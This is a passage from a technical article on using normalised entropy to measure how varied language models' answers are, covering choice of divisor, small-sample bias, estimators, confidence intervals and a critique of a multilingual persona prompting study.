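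This is Shannon's requirement about breaking one choice into two, written for any number of branches. If a 90/10 split conceals two equally popular reasons on each side, the four shares are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and

H(reasons) = 0.325 + (0.9 × 0.693) + (0.1 × 0.693) = 1.018 nats

1.018 ÷ ln 4 = 0.734

The score has risen from 0.469 to 0.734 although just as many replies agree as before.

| Agree 1 / agree 2 / disagree 1 / disagree 2 | Agreement score | Reason score |
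|---|---|---|
| 90 / 0 / 10 / 0 | 0.469 | 0.234 |
| 45 / 45 / 5 / 5 | 0.469 | 0.734 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 / 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Because ln 4 is twice ln 2, the reason score here is the average of the agreement score and the mean normalised entropy of the reasons within each side, weighted by the size of each side. A reason score of 0.5 can come from a model that always agrees and gives each of two reasons half the time, or from one that agrees half the time and always gives the same reason on each side. The agreement score is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

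Merging options never raises the entropy, since the second term of the chain rule can't be negative. But it can raise the normalised score, because it also shrinks the divisor. In the last row of the table, merging raises the score from 0.5 to 1.

The chain rule applies to one set of answers sorted in two ways. Showing the model two options instead of four is a different experiment and may change the answers.

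### The most that a few answers can reach

Wang and colleagues divide the entropy by the attainable maximum, the largest entropy that k answers can have over m options. They do so because they collected three answers per statement from each prompting method, and up to five when they varied the number of languages. Three answers can't divide evenly between "agree" and "disagree", so their entropy can't reach ln 2.

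To derive it, let n be the number of answers that an option receives. Its share is n/k, and the entropy becomes

H = ln k − (1/k) Σ n ln n

The entropy is greatest when Σ n ln n is smallest. Suppose one option has at least two more answers than another. Moving one answer from the larger to the smaller reduces the sum, because x ln x gets steeper as x grows, so the larger option loses more than the smaller one gains. We can repeat this until no two counts differ by more than one. Let q be k/m rounded down, and let r = k − mq be the remainder. Then r options have q + 1 answers each, the other m − r have q, and

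H_max(k, m) = −r × ((q + 1)/k) × ln((q + 1)/k) − (m − r) × (q/k) × ln(q/k)

(A term with q = 0 counts as 0.) For three answers over two options, q = 1 and r = 1, so the counts are 2 and 1:

H_max(3, 2) = (2/3 × 0.405) + (1/3 × 1.099) = 0.270 + 0.366 = 0.637 nats

| Answers (k) | Maximum over 2 options | Maximum over 4 options |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.637 | 1.099 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 5 | 0.673 | 1.332 |

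These match the values in the paper's appendix. With them, a set of answers of any size can score 1. Dividing by ln m doesn't allow this, because three answers with three different reasons would score only 1.099 ÷ 1.386 = 0.792 when m is 4.

The drawback is that identical shares can get different scores. Two "agree" and one "disagree" score 1, because three answers can't be split more evenly between two options. Four "agree" and two "disagree" have the same shares but score 0.637 ÷ 0.693 = 0.918, because six answers could have been split evenly. With three answers and two options, the only possible scores are 0 and 1. Giving every set of answers the same maximum score also doesn't remove the error that comes from having few answers.

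The attainable maximum equals ln m whenever the number of answers, k, is a multiple of the number of options, m, and the two are close when k is much larger than m. For 30 names sorted into the eight regions that Wang and colleagues use, the attainable maximum is 2.072 and ln 8 is 2.079. The difference matters when there are many options and few answers. *The Well-Being Palette* (2026), a study of a tool that lets employees describe their working life by choosing from 72 words, notes that dividing by ln 72 would not correct for unequal opportunities to respond. Someone who picked 20 words in a month could score at most ln 20 ÷ ln 72 = 0.70, even if all 20 were different.

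### When the list of categories is open

The attainable maximum also explains the divisor that Wang and colleagues use for nationality and ethnicity. If there are at least as many categories as answers, k answers are spread most evenly when each falls in a different category, and the formula reduces to ln k. Thirty names can represent at most 30 countries, so the divisor is ln 30 whether the full list has 50 countries or 195.

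Thirty names from 30 countries therefore score 1 when the entropy is divided by ln 30, and 3.401 ÷ 5.273 = 0.645 when it is divided by ln 195. The first score compares the list with the most varied list of 30 names possible. The second compares it with an even spread over the world's 195 countries, which is impossible with only 30 names.

Scores based on ln k are comparable only when k is the same. A model that names Americans and Britons in equal numbers scores ln 2 ÷ ln 30 = 0.204 after 30 names and ln 2 ÷ ln 300 = 0.122 after 300. The score falls because the maximum possible entropy has grown, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

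The score also depends on what k counts. For individual animals, as opposed to classes of animal, *MAxBench* divides by the log of the number of outputs, 150, because no complete list of animals exists. For days of the week, it can divide by the log of the number of known options. One output can mention several animals, so the score can exceed its intended maximum of 1. For example, 200 different animals mentioned once each across 150 outputs would score ln 200 ÷ ln 150 = 1.06. The researchers justify their choice on the grounds that their outputs averaged fewer than one mention each, and they suggest a larger divisor where that isn't the case.

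The remaining option is to divide by the log of the number of categories observed, as in Pielou's evenness. This divisor is still used for language models. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people's and models' answers to word-association and sentence-completion tasks, and uses normalised entropy to measure how evenly words are used across the observed vocabulary.

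This divisor is a poor choice for comparing how varied two models' answers are, because adding a new category can lower the score. A list of 15 Americans and 15 Britons scores 1. If a Kenyan replaces one of the Americans, the entropy rises from 0.693 to 0.816 nats, but the divisor rises from ln 2 to ln 3, so the score drops to 0.816 ÷ 1.099 = 0.742. When every name comes from one country, the divisor is ln 1 = 0 and the score is undefined, so researchers have to set it to 0 by convention.

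### A shared list of answers

Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024), in *Growing a Tail*, built a list of categories from the answers themselves. They asked eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, for three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting. Each model answered each question ten times, giving about 30 items. For each question, the researchers pooled every item that any model gave under any prompt or temperature. They smoothed the counts by entering 1/A instead of 0 for any pooled item a model never gave, where A is the number of items on the list. They did not divide the resulting entropy by a maximum.

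Take a pooled list of 100 items and a model that gives the same three people ten times each. The other 97 items get a count of 0.01 each, so the total is 30.97. Each of the three people has a share of 0.323, each of the others has 0.000323, and

H = (3 × 0.323 × 1.130) + (97 × 0.000323 × 8.038) = 1.095 + 0.252 = 1.347 nats

| 30 answers, pooled list of 100 | Entropy before smoothing | Entropy after smoothing |
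|---|---|---|
| The same item 30 times | 0 | 0.288 |
| Three items, ten times each | 1.099 | 1.347 |
| 30 different items | 3.401 | 3.529 |

The researchers pooled answers because different settings produce different sets of answers, which could make a simple comparison unfair. Undivided entropy doesn't have this problem, because an answer with a count of 0 adds nothing to it, however long the list is. Pooling does give normalised scores a common divisor, ln A. Smoothing also makes a small allowance for answers that a model might have given but didn't.

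However, smoothing raises the lowest scores most, as the researchers acknowledge, so it narrows the gap between repetitive and varied models. A model that always gives the same answer no longer scores 0, and its score depends on the other models in the study. If they produced 1,000 different items between them instead of 100, the score in the first row of the table would rise from 0.288 to 0.365.

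The effect is visible in the published results. These must be in bits, because people's answers scored 4.6 to 4.7, and the entropy of 30 answers can't exceed 3.4 nats, or about 3.5 with smoothing. GPT-4 and Gemini each named five different people when asked the nineteenth-century question in its basic form. Five items can have an entropy of at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, but the reported average is 2.4. Smoothing over a list of 100 would raise the limit to about 2.65, so it can explain the excess.

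It can't explain the average entropy of 3.8 bits that the paper gives for the same two models when the prompt began by asking for diverse perspectives. The models named nine different people on average, which limits their average entropy to 3.17 bits, or about 3.5 with smoothing. One of the two published averages, nine people or 3.8 bits, is probably wrong.

### Neutral answers and refusals

Adding "it depends" or "don't know" to the options changes m, and may also draw answers away from the other options. The chain rule separates the two parts of the resulting entropy:

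H = H(neutral or definite) + share of definite answers × H(definite answers)

For the earlier example of 45 "agree", 5 "disagree" and 50 refusals, this gives 0.693 + (0.5 × 0.325) = 0.856 nats, as before. Counting the refusals raised that score, but counting neutral answers can also lower one. If a model says "it depends" 80 times out of 100 and picks each of two definite answers ten times, the definite answers alone score 1. With "equal preference" as a fourth, unused option, the entropy is

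H = 0.500 + (0.2 × 0.693) = 0.639 nats

0.639 ÷ ln 4 = 0.461

Models can choose neutral options often. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they put first, and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as replies. The share of neutral replies ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. The researchers left these replies out when they ranked each model's values. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, this raised the correlation between its stated ranking and its forced choices in moral dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7. When they allowed neutral replies in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. They conclude that future studies should model neutrality explicitly instead of discarding it.

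By contrast, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, found that adding "Skip" or "Prefer not to answer" rarely moved the models' remaining preferences by more than 5 percentage points. The two findings are compatible because the earlier one mainly concerns how often models choose a neutral option, while this one concerns how their definite answers divide. Even so, a five-point shift can change the entropy score considerably when the split is already uneven. Moving from 90/10 to 95/5 lowers the score from 0.469 to 0.286, whereas moving from 50/50 to 55/45 lowers it only from 1 to 0.993.

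Discarding replies also reduces k. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a method for solving logic problems, generates 20 drafts per question, keeps those that lead to exactly one of the listed options, and divides the entropy of the answers by the log of the number of options. With five options, the entropy of 20 valid answers can reach ln 5, which gives a score of 1. If only three drafts are valid, the score can't exceed ln 3 ÷ ln 5 = 0.683, so questions with many failed drafts have a lower maximum score.

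Whether to count neutral answers depends on the purpose. Someone studying what users read should count every reply, including refusals. Someone studying how a model's definite opinions are split can leave out the neutral answers and report what share of the replies they make up. Readers can then use the chain rule to calculate the full entropy.

### What a report must state

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found over 100 names for diversity measures in 188 papers, with some names covering more than one measure. It asks researchers to state which items they counted, which categories they sorted them into, and why they chose their measure. For normalised entropy, a reader also needs:

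- the question as the model saw it, with the options in the order shown
- the method of sorting replies into categories, including any merging
- the number of answers to each question, and whether one reply can supply several
- the number of neutral, refused and invalid replies, and what happened to them
- any pooling or smoothing
- the logarithm's base, and the divisor as both a formula and a number
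- the method of averaging over questions

Omitting even a small detail from this list can change the result. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a guide to simulating social networks with language models, a question offering "Donald Trump" or "Kamala Harris" ranked third for entropy among the survey questions being considered, but 40th when the names were reversed.

The base of the logarithm matters when a paper reports entropies without dividing them by the maximum. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which simulates people's attitudes to retirement, defines entropy with base-2 logarithms and gives the maximum for a seven-point scale as log₂ 7 = 1.95. But log₂ 7 is 2.81, and 1.95 is ln 7. One of its reported entropies is 1.10, which is 0.39 of the maximum if the unit is bits and 0.57 if it is nats. All the entropies it reports are below 1.95, so they could be in either unit.

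Normalising each question's entropy and then averaging gives a different result from averaging the entropies and dividing by the average maximum. Suppose a model splits its answers 50/50 on a two-option question and always gives the same answer to a ten-option question. The normalised scores are 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.5. Dividing the total entropy by the total of the maxima, which is equivalent to averaging first, gives 0.693 ÷ (0.693 + 2.303) = 0.231.

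The simplest solution is to publish the number of answers in each category for every question. *MemBubble* (2026), a test of how an assistant's memory affects the variety of its answers, provides part of this information. It uses a language model to sort responses into classes of equivalent answers, then reports the number of classes and the undivided entropy in bits. A reader who also knows the number of responses can apply any of the divisors above, but needs the number of answers in each class to see how merging two classes would change the score.

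## How many answers does the measure need?

If a model's true split on a question is 90/10, a researcher needs about 350 independent answers to measure its normalised entropy to within 0.1, and about 1,400 to measure it to within 0.05. With a handful of answers, the score is also too low on average, so averaging the results of many small studies would not give the right value. Neither problem arises when a researcher reads the option probabilities directly instead of counting replies.

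### Why the score is too low on average

If we collect ten answers from the 90/10 model, the most likely result is nine "agree" and one "disagree", which gives the correct score of 0.469. Getting no "disagree" answers lowers the score by 0.469, to 0, but getting two raises it by only 0.253, to 0.722. These errors don't cancel, so the average score over all possible sets of ten answers is 0.38, which is too low.

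Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, gives a short proof that this happens with any distribution. Write p for an option's true share and p̂ for its share of the answers collected. Then

−Σ p̂ ln p̂ = −Σ p̂ ln p − Σ p̂ ln(p̂/p)

The observed shares equal the true shares on average, so the average of the first term on the right is the true entropy. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the observed shares from the true ones, which is never negative. The observed entropy is therefore lower than the true entropy, on average, by the average divergence, unless the model always gives the same answer.

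With many answers, the divergence is close to half of Σ (p̂ − p)²/p. For N independent answers, (p̂ − p)² averages p(1 − p)/N, so the sum averages Σ (1 − p)/N = (m − 1)/N, and

average shortfall ≈ (m − 1)/(2N) nats

where m is the number of options that the model has any chance of choosing. Adding this amount back is called the Miller–Madow correction, after work that Miller published in 1955. For 30 answers over eight categories it is 7/60 = 0.117 nats, or 0.117 ÷ 2.079 = 0.056 on the normalised scale. Paninski also gives an exact formula for the average observed entropy. For a model that picks all eight categories equally often, the exact shortfall is 0.126 nats, so the approximation is good here.

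A model that uses only two of the eight categories has a shortfall of about 1/60 = 0.017 nats. Uncorrected scores therefore understate the difference between this model and one that uses all eight evenly by about 0.1 nats. Researchers rarely know how many categories a model could use, so the version of the correction in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) counts only the categories that appeared in the sample.

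The bias can also create differences that don't exist. Suppose a model answers by flipping a coin, whatever the order of the options, and we collect five answers in each of two orders. The average entropy within an order is 0.577 nats, but the average entropy of all ten answers together is 0.640. The order therefore seems to carry 0.063 nats of information when it carries none. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, found that this bias had inflated a published effect. When they repeated a study of the association between gendered nouns and the adjectives that modify them, a better estimator reduced the normalised association in Italian from 20.0% to 11.4%. The effect remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages they tested.

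### Open lists of categories

The approximation requires many more answers than categories. Suppose a model names people from 195 countries with equal probability. The true entropy is 5.27 nats, but the observed entropy of 30 names can't exceed ln 30 = 3.40 and averages 3.30, a shortfall of 1.97. The Miller–Madow correction with m = 195 adds 194/60 = 3.23 nats, which raises the estimate to 6.53, well above the maximum of 5.27. Setting m to the number of countries that appear, about 28 on average, adds just 0.45. Paninski shows that when answers are very scarce, this second version recovers only half a nat, however large the shortfall.

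In 2003 Chao and Shen proposed an estimator for ecologists, who face the same problem with species they haven't yet seen. It uses the number of categories that appear exactly once, f. If many categories have appeared only once, the next answer has a good chance of belonging to a new one, and f/N estimates that chance. The estimator multiplies every observed share by C = 1 − f/N to leave room for unseen categories. It then divides each term by the probability that a category of that size would appear at all:

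H = −Σ Cp̂ ln(Cp̂) ÷ (1 − (1 − Cp̂)^N)

Suppose 30 names include 16 Americans, 6 Britons, 3 Koreans and one person from each of five other countries. Then f = 5 and C = 0.833.

| Estimate | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Observed shares | 1.454 | 4.3 |
| Miller–Madow | 1.571 | 4.8 |
| Chao–Shen | 1.756 | 5.8 |

The corrected figures estimate the entropy of the distribution that the 30 names were drawn from, and that entropy may exceed ln 30. They should therefore be divided by the log of the number of countries in a stated list, or left as effective numbers. Strimmer's R function *entropy.ChaoShen* calculates the estimate from a list of counts.

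Such corrections help with language models' answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) sorted five models' answers by meaning and compared entropy estimates from ten answers with a reference value from 100. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 1.64 to 2.04 for estimates from the observed shares, 0.96 to 1.31 for Chao–Shen, and 0.69 to 0.83 for the paper's own hybrid method, which also uses the similarity between answers.

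*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) tested eight estimators on ten samples from each of 72 artificial distributions. When there were more categories than samples, the typical error was 0.81 to 1.39 nats for observed shares, 0.57 to 0.74 for Chao–Shen and 0.49 to 0.60 for the paper's new method. These are still large errors. No estimator of entropy is unbiased for every distribution, and all of them need some answers to repeat. If all 30 names came from different countries, C would be 0 and the Chao–Shen formula would have no value. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested corrections on a related information measure in neural networks when there were almost no repeats. Miller–Madow gave negative values, which are obviously wrong, while Chao–Shen made the much less noticeable error of barely changing the uncorrected figure.

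All these methods also assume that the answers are independent. Wang and colleagues collected 30 names per question from three replies of ten names each. If a model gives nearly the same list each time, the 30 names contain little more information than ten, and the shortfall is larger than the formulas estimate.

### Three answers to an agree-or-disagree question

With the attainable maximum as the divisor, three answers score 0 if they are unanimous and 1 if they split two to one. If each answer is independently "agree" with probability p, the expected score is the probability of a split:

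1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two random answers differ. With two options it is 2p(1 − p), so the expected three-answer score is exactly 1.5 times the index.

| True split | Normalised entropy | Gini–Simpson index | Expected score from three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 60/40 | 0.971 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 70/30 | 0.881 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
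| 80/20 | 0.722 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 90/10 | 0.469 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

A study that averages three-answer scores is therefore measuring the Gini–Simpson index on a different scale, whatever it calls the result. That index is a respectable measure of variety and is easier to estimate than entropy. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that two answers match, which is the sum of n(n − 1) over the options divided by N(N − 1), where n is each option's count and N is the total number of answers. For a two-to-one split this is 2/6, so the estimated index is 1 − 2/6 = 2/3. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1, the same as the score.

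The expected score is still proportional to the probability of disagreement when the three answers come from different prompts, as they did in Wang and colleagues' study. In a two-to-one split, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the expected score is 1.5 times the average probability that answers to two different prompts disagree. The expected score can exceed 0.75. For example, if the English and Chinese prompts always produce "agree" and the Japanese prompt always produces "disagree", the score is always 1.

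### Comparing different numbers of answers

Even after division by the attainable maximum, the expected score depends on how many answers there are.

| Number of answers | Expected score, 50/50 model | Expected score, 90/10 model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.47 |

Wang and colleagues compared prompting in three, four and five languages, with one answer per language, and reported that diversity rose between three and five. But part of that rise may come from the number of answers alone, because the expected agreement score of a model that flips a coin rises by 0.11 between three answers and five, even if the extra languages have no effect. The expected score doesn't always rise with each added answer. For a model that chooses evenly among four reasons, the expected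 reason score is 0.70 with three answers, 0.66 with four and 0.76 with five.

Ecologists compare samples of unequal size by rarefaction: they average the larger sample's score over every possible subset the size of the smaller sample. Five answers split four to one contain ten sets of three, six of which include both answers, so the rarefied score is 0.6. A three-to-two split gives 0.9. For the coin-flipping model, the rarefied score averages 0.75 over its possible samples of five, the same as the three-answer figure.

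Rarefying five languages to three changes the question, though, because each subset leaves out two languages. Collecting the same total number of answers in every condition would be better. Sixty answers, for example, could be split into 20 in each of three languages, 15 in each of four, or 12 in each of five.

### Averaging over questions

Adding questions reduces the random error in an average score but not its bias. Suppose a researcher can collect 3,000 replies from a model that splits 90/10 on every question. Asking 1,000 questions three times each gives an average near 0.27, with a standard error of 0.014. Asking 100 questions 30 times each gives an average near 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.017. The second average is much closer to the true value of 0.469, but 100 questions represent a wide subject less well than 1,000 do, which matters when questions differ a lot.

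An average of three-answer scores also can't be converted into an average entropy, because different mixtures of questions can give the same score. An average of 0.27 could come from a 90/10 split on every question, which has a normalised entropy of 0.469. It could also come from even splits on 36% of questions and unanimity on the rest (0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27), which gives an average normalised entropy of 0.36. For repeated answers to the same prompt, these two cases are the extremes, so the true average entropy lies between 0.36 and 0.469.

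### Precision and confidence intervals

For large samples, Paninski gives the variance of the observed entropy as the variance of the surprise, −ln p, divided by N. With two options the variance of the surprise is p(1 − p) × (ln(p/(1 − p)))². For a 90/10 split this is 0.09 × 2.197² = 0.4345, and its square root is 0.659. To get within 0.1 of the true normalised score 95% of the time, the number of answers must be about

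N = (1.96 × 0.659 ÷ (0.1 × 0.693))² = 347

| True split | Answers for a margin of 0.1 | Answers for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 28 | 55 |
| 70/30 | 120 | 480 |
| 90/10 | 350 | 1,390 |

An even split between two answers needs a separate calculation, because both answers are equally surprising and the formula gives a variance of 0. In that case, the observed entropy can only err by being too low. With open categories, a small variance can be misleading. If thirty country names are drawn from 195 with equal probability, the observed entropies cluster tightly around 3.30 nats, almost 2 nats below the true value. Paninski warns that standard error bars drastically understate the error in such cases.

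Many researchers calculate intervals with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed answers, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. If all three answers are identical, every resample is too, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. This happens 25% of the time with a model that splits 50/50 and 73% of the time with one that splits 90/10. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) calls the method "particularly unsuited" to samples with zero entropy. With a two-to-one split, a third of the resamples are unanimous, so the bootstrap average is 0.667 and the usual bias correction gives 1 + (1 − 0.667) = 1.333, which is above the maximum.

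*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that simple bootstrap intervals for a single share were also unreliable when the share was 0.9 or 0.95. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling gave acceptable results at any sample size. When the categories are not fixed in advance, Chao and colleagues resample from an estimated distribution that gives some probability to categories not yet seen. For an average over many questions, the researcher can resample whole questions, but the interval will still be around the biased average.

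With two options, it is simpler to calculate an interval for the share of "agree" answers and convert its ends into scores. If the interval includes 50%, the upper score is 1. For 27 "agree" answers out of 30, the Wilson method, a standard one for shares, gives an interval of 74.4% to 96.5%. These ends convert to normalised entropies of 0.82 and 0.22, a very wide range around the observed 0.469.

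The same approach works for unanimous answers. If a model has a probability q of disagreeing, it agrees N times in a row with probability (1 − q)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest q that is still reasonably compatible with the data. After three identical answers that limit is 63%, so any normalised entropy from 0 to 1 remains possible. After 30 it is 9.5%, which allows a normalised entropy of up to 0.45. After 100 it is still 3%, which allows up to 0.19.

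## What does it show about agree or disagree questions?

When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about contested social rules three times in English, all three replies took the same side on 92.4% of the statements. When they asked once each in English, Chinese and Japanese, with a matching persona for each language, the figure was 75.3%. They report these results as normalised agreement entropies of 0.076 and 0.247. Three replies score 0 if they are unanimous and 1 if they aren't, so the average score is the share of statements on which the replies split.

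### The experiment

The statements come from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 292,000 rules about everyday behaviour. Paid crowd workers read 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories, and wrote the rules that each one brought to mind, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Wang and colleagues kept only controversial rules. They probably used about 500, since 24 of their 28 agreement scores are multiples of 0.002, or one in 500.

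For each statement, the model under test had to choose one of GPT-4o's four options, two agreeing and two disagreeing. For "It's not okay to spend money on things you could do yourself", the reasons for agreeing were saving money and learning responsibility, and the reasons for disagreeing were saving time and getting better work from a professional.

Each condition produced three replies per statement:

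- **Paraphrased English:** three wordings of a prompt that begins "You are a helpful assistant".
- **High temperature:** the same prompts at a temperature of 1.3.
- **Random personas:** characters such as a Hollywood hiring manager, a biologist and a nightclub security guard.
- **Language label:** an "English-speaking", "Chinese-speaking" or "Japanese-speaking" assistant, with the prompts either all in English or each in its own language.
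- **Full persona:** a name, country, birthplace and favourite food as well, again either all in English or in three languages. The English persona is Emily Foster, who was born in New York and likes pizza.

The table gives the agreement score followed by the reason score.

| Prompts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased English | 0.076 / 0.079 | 0.050 / 0.089 | 0.048 / 0.050 | 0.064 / 0.094 |
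| High temperature | 0.128 / 0.161 | 0.058 / 0.121 | 0.056 / 0.068 | 0.164 / 0.236 |
| Random personas | 0.150 / 0.166 | 0.088 / 0.128 | 0.122 / 0.135 | 0.086 / 0.143 |
| Language label, in English | 0.172 / 0.191 | 0.096 / 0.127 | 0.086 / 0.105 | 0.208 / 0.257 |
| Language label, three languages | 0.210 / 0.249 | 0.176 / 0.299 | 0.218 / 0.262 | 0.465 / 0.555 |
| Full persona, in English | 0.245 / 0.280 | 0.102 / 0.167 | 0.170 / 0.280 | 0.070 / 0.164 |
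| Full persona, three languages | 0.247 / 0.300 | 0.190 / 0.304 | 0.222 / 0.304 | 0.469 / 0.471 |

Rewording the prompt, raising the temperature and adding random personas all left every model unanimous on more than 80% of the statements. The full persona in three languages gave each model its highest agreement score, and the differences from high temperature and random personas were statistically significant.

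Wang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the use of several languages, an explanation that fits the results for Llama 8B but not GPT-4o. With the full persona, switching from English to three languages raised Llama 8B's agreement score from 0.070 to 0.469. The same change added 0.002 to GPT-4o's score, or about one statement in 500. Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain came from the persona. In preliminary tests, changing the language without adding a cultural label did not increase variety.

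In a further test with three to five languages, GPT-4o's replies varied more with languages that have plenty of training text, such as Spanish and French, whereas GPT-4o-mini's varied more with languages that have less, such as Nepali and Thai.

### What the reason scores add

Reason scores are harder to interpret, because three replies over four options can score only 0, 0.58 or 1. A two-to-one split scores 0.58 (0.637 ÷ 1.099). In the table below, options A and B agree with the statement, and C and D disagree.

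| Three replies | Agreement score | Reason score |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0 | 0 |
| A, A, B | 0 | 0.58 |
| A, A, C | 1 | 0.58 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |

On its own, an average reason score of 0.300 could mean that 30% of statements drew three different options, or that 52% drew two. The agreement score narrows this down. Each side has only two reasons, so three different options always include both sides. Let x be the share of statements on which the replies gave different reasons for the same side, and z the share that drew three different options. For GPT-4o with the full persona in three languages,

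0.300 = 0.579 × (x + 0.247 − z) + z

Since z must lie between 0 and 0.247, x must lie between 9% and 27%. With paraphrased English prompts, x is at most 6%.

The same calculation explains why Llama 8B, with the full persona in English, had a reason score of 0.164 but an agreement score of only 0.070. Its replies must have taken the same side for different reasons on 16% to 21% of statements, and taken different sides on 7%.

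### Why the ratios look so large

Wang and colleagues report that multilingual prompting raised agreement entropy by a factor of up to 7.3, based on Llama 8B's increase from 0.064 to 0.469. This means the share of statements with split replies rose from 6.4% to 46.9%, which is a large change. But a ratio with such a small denominator is unstable. If there were 500 statements, 6.4% would be 32 of them, and the 95% interval around that share would run from 4.6% to 8.9%. Dividing 0.469 by each end of that interval gives a range of 5.3 to 10.3.

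Ratios can also make similar gains look different. GPT-4o's score rose by 0.171 and Llama 70B's by 0.174, so the share of split statements grew by about 17 percentage points in both. But GPT-4o's score multiplied by 3.3 and Llama 70B's by 4.6, because Llama 70B started lower, at 0.048 compared with 0.076. If we count unanimous statements instead of split ones, GPT-4o's share falls from 92.4% to 75.3%, a relative drop of less than a fifth.

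A difference in percentage points avoids these problems, and readers can picture it. "The replies split on 17 more statements in every 100" is more informative than "agreement entropy more than tripled".

### How often would people split?

Whether a score of 0.076 is low depends on what it is compared with. Wang and colleagues describe their statements as ones that 25% to 75% of annotators agreed with, which seems to provide a human baseline. If a share p of people agree with a statement, the probability that three people chosen at random will not all give the same answer is 3p(1 − p). That is 56% when p is 25% or 75%, and 75% when opinion is evenly divided. Every score in the experiment is below this range, including Llama 8B's 46.9%.

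The dataset records workers' estimates of how many people agree with each rule, not actual levels of agreement. Forbes and colleagues asked workers what portion of people "probably agree" with the rule, and offered the answers under 1%, 5–25%, about 50%, 75–90% and over 90%. Only the middle answer, described as "Controversial (people naturally disagree)", lies fully inside the 25–75% range, so the selected statements are probably the ones that received it.

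The label is therefore a guess about other people's opinions. It may also reflect the worker's own view, because the instructions let workers use this question to show that they disagreed with a rule.

The guesses don't seem to be reliable either. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that a single person labelled most of the rules. For 400 rules that 50 people each rated, they measured agreement between raters using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and got −0.032. All the raters lived in the United States and answered between November 2019 and May 2020.

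If we select statements because one person guessed "about 50%", and such guesses are mostly noise, many of the statements will be less divisive than the guesses suggest. So the range of 56% to 75% is probably too high, but we can't tell by how much without asking people for their own views.

GPT-4o's English replies almost certainly vary less than people's would. With paraphrased English prompts, GPT-4o split on only 7.6% of statements. To match that, people would have to divide about 97 to 3 on every statement, or divide evenly on one statement in ten and be unanimous on the rest. Neither seems plausible for statements about drug use, family reunions and living with a roommate of the opposite sex.

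The multilingual result is less clear. A 91 to 9 split on every statement would be enough to match GPT-4o's 24.7%, and a split that lopsided is easier to believe for some of these rules. A fair comparison would also require three people with the backgrounds that the prompts describe, one each from the United States, China and Japan. We can't infer from American workers' guesses how often those three people would disagree.

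### What the model was asked to do

Many people would respond to "It is wrong to do drugs" by saying that it depends, but none of the four options allows this. A model that would otherwise have stayed neutral has to pick a side, and its choice may depend on something trivial.

One possible explanation is the order of the options. In Wang and colleagues' printed examples, and in the template they gave GPT-4o for writing the options, the two agreeing options come before the two disagreeing ones. If they kept this order throughout, a model with a strong preference for option A would appear to agree with everything, and its English replies would all be the same. If that preference changed with the language of the prompt, its replies across languages would differ for reasons unrelated to the statement.

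This possibility matters most for Llama 8B, because its score rose the most and letter bias tends to be strongest in small models. To check comprehension, Wang and colleagues gave the models questions with one sensible option and three nonsensical ones. Llama 8B chose the sensible option on 9 out of 10 in each of the three languages, so it evidently wasn't picking letters at random. But a model can pass that test and still lean towards A when all four options are reasonable. Repeating the experiment with the options shuffled would show whether this happened.

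The machine-written reasons may also have influenced which side the models took. One option for disagreeing with "It is wrong to do drugs" is that drugs have spiritual or medicinal uses in some contexts, so using them may not be "universally wrong". Someone who thinks drug use is nearly always wrong could choose that option, but would probably pick "agree" if the only choices were "agree" and "disagree".

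Reason entropy also depends on how different the two reasons on each side are. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for options, they showed it a sample answer for the statement that you shouldn't feel obliged to attend family reunions. The sample's two reasons for disagreeing were that reunions maintain family bonds and that time with relatives creates new memories. If GPT-4o wrote pairs this similar, a switch between the two reasons in one of them would count as much as a switch between addiction and impaired judgement as reasons to avoid drugs.

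Most of the English prompts also ask for the most appropriate choice "based on your social and cultural background". A helpful assistant has no such background, so the phrase encourages the model to play a character. With the full persona, the prompt names the character, such as Huimin Chen, a man born in Beijing who likes Peking duck. The task is then closer to predicting what three different people would say, and a higher score shows that the model portrays them differently.

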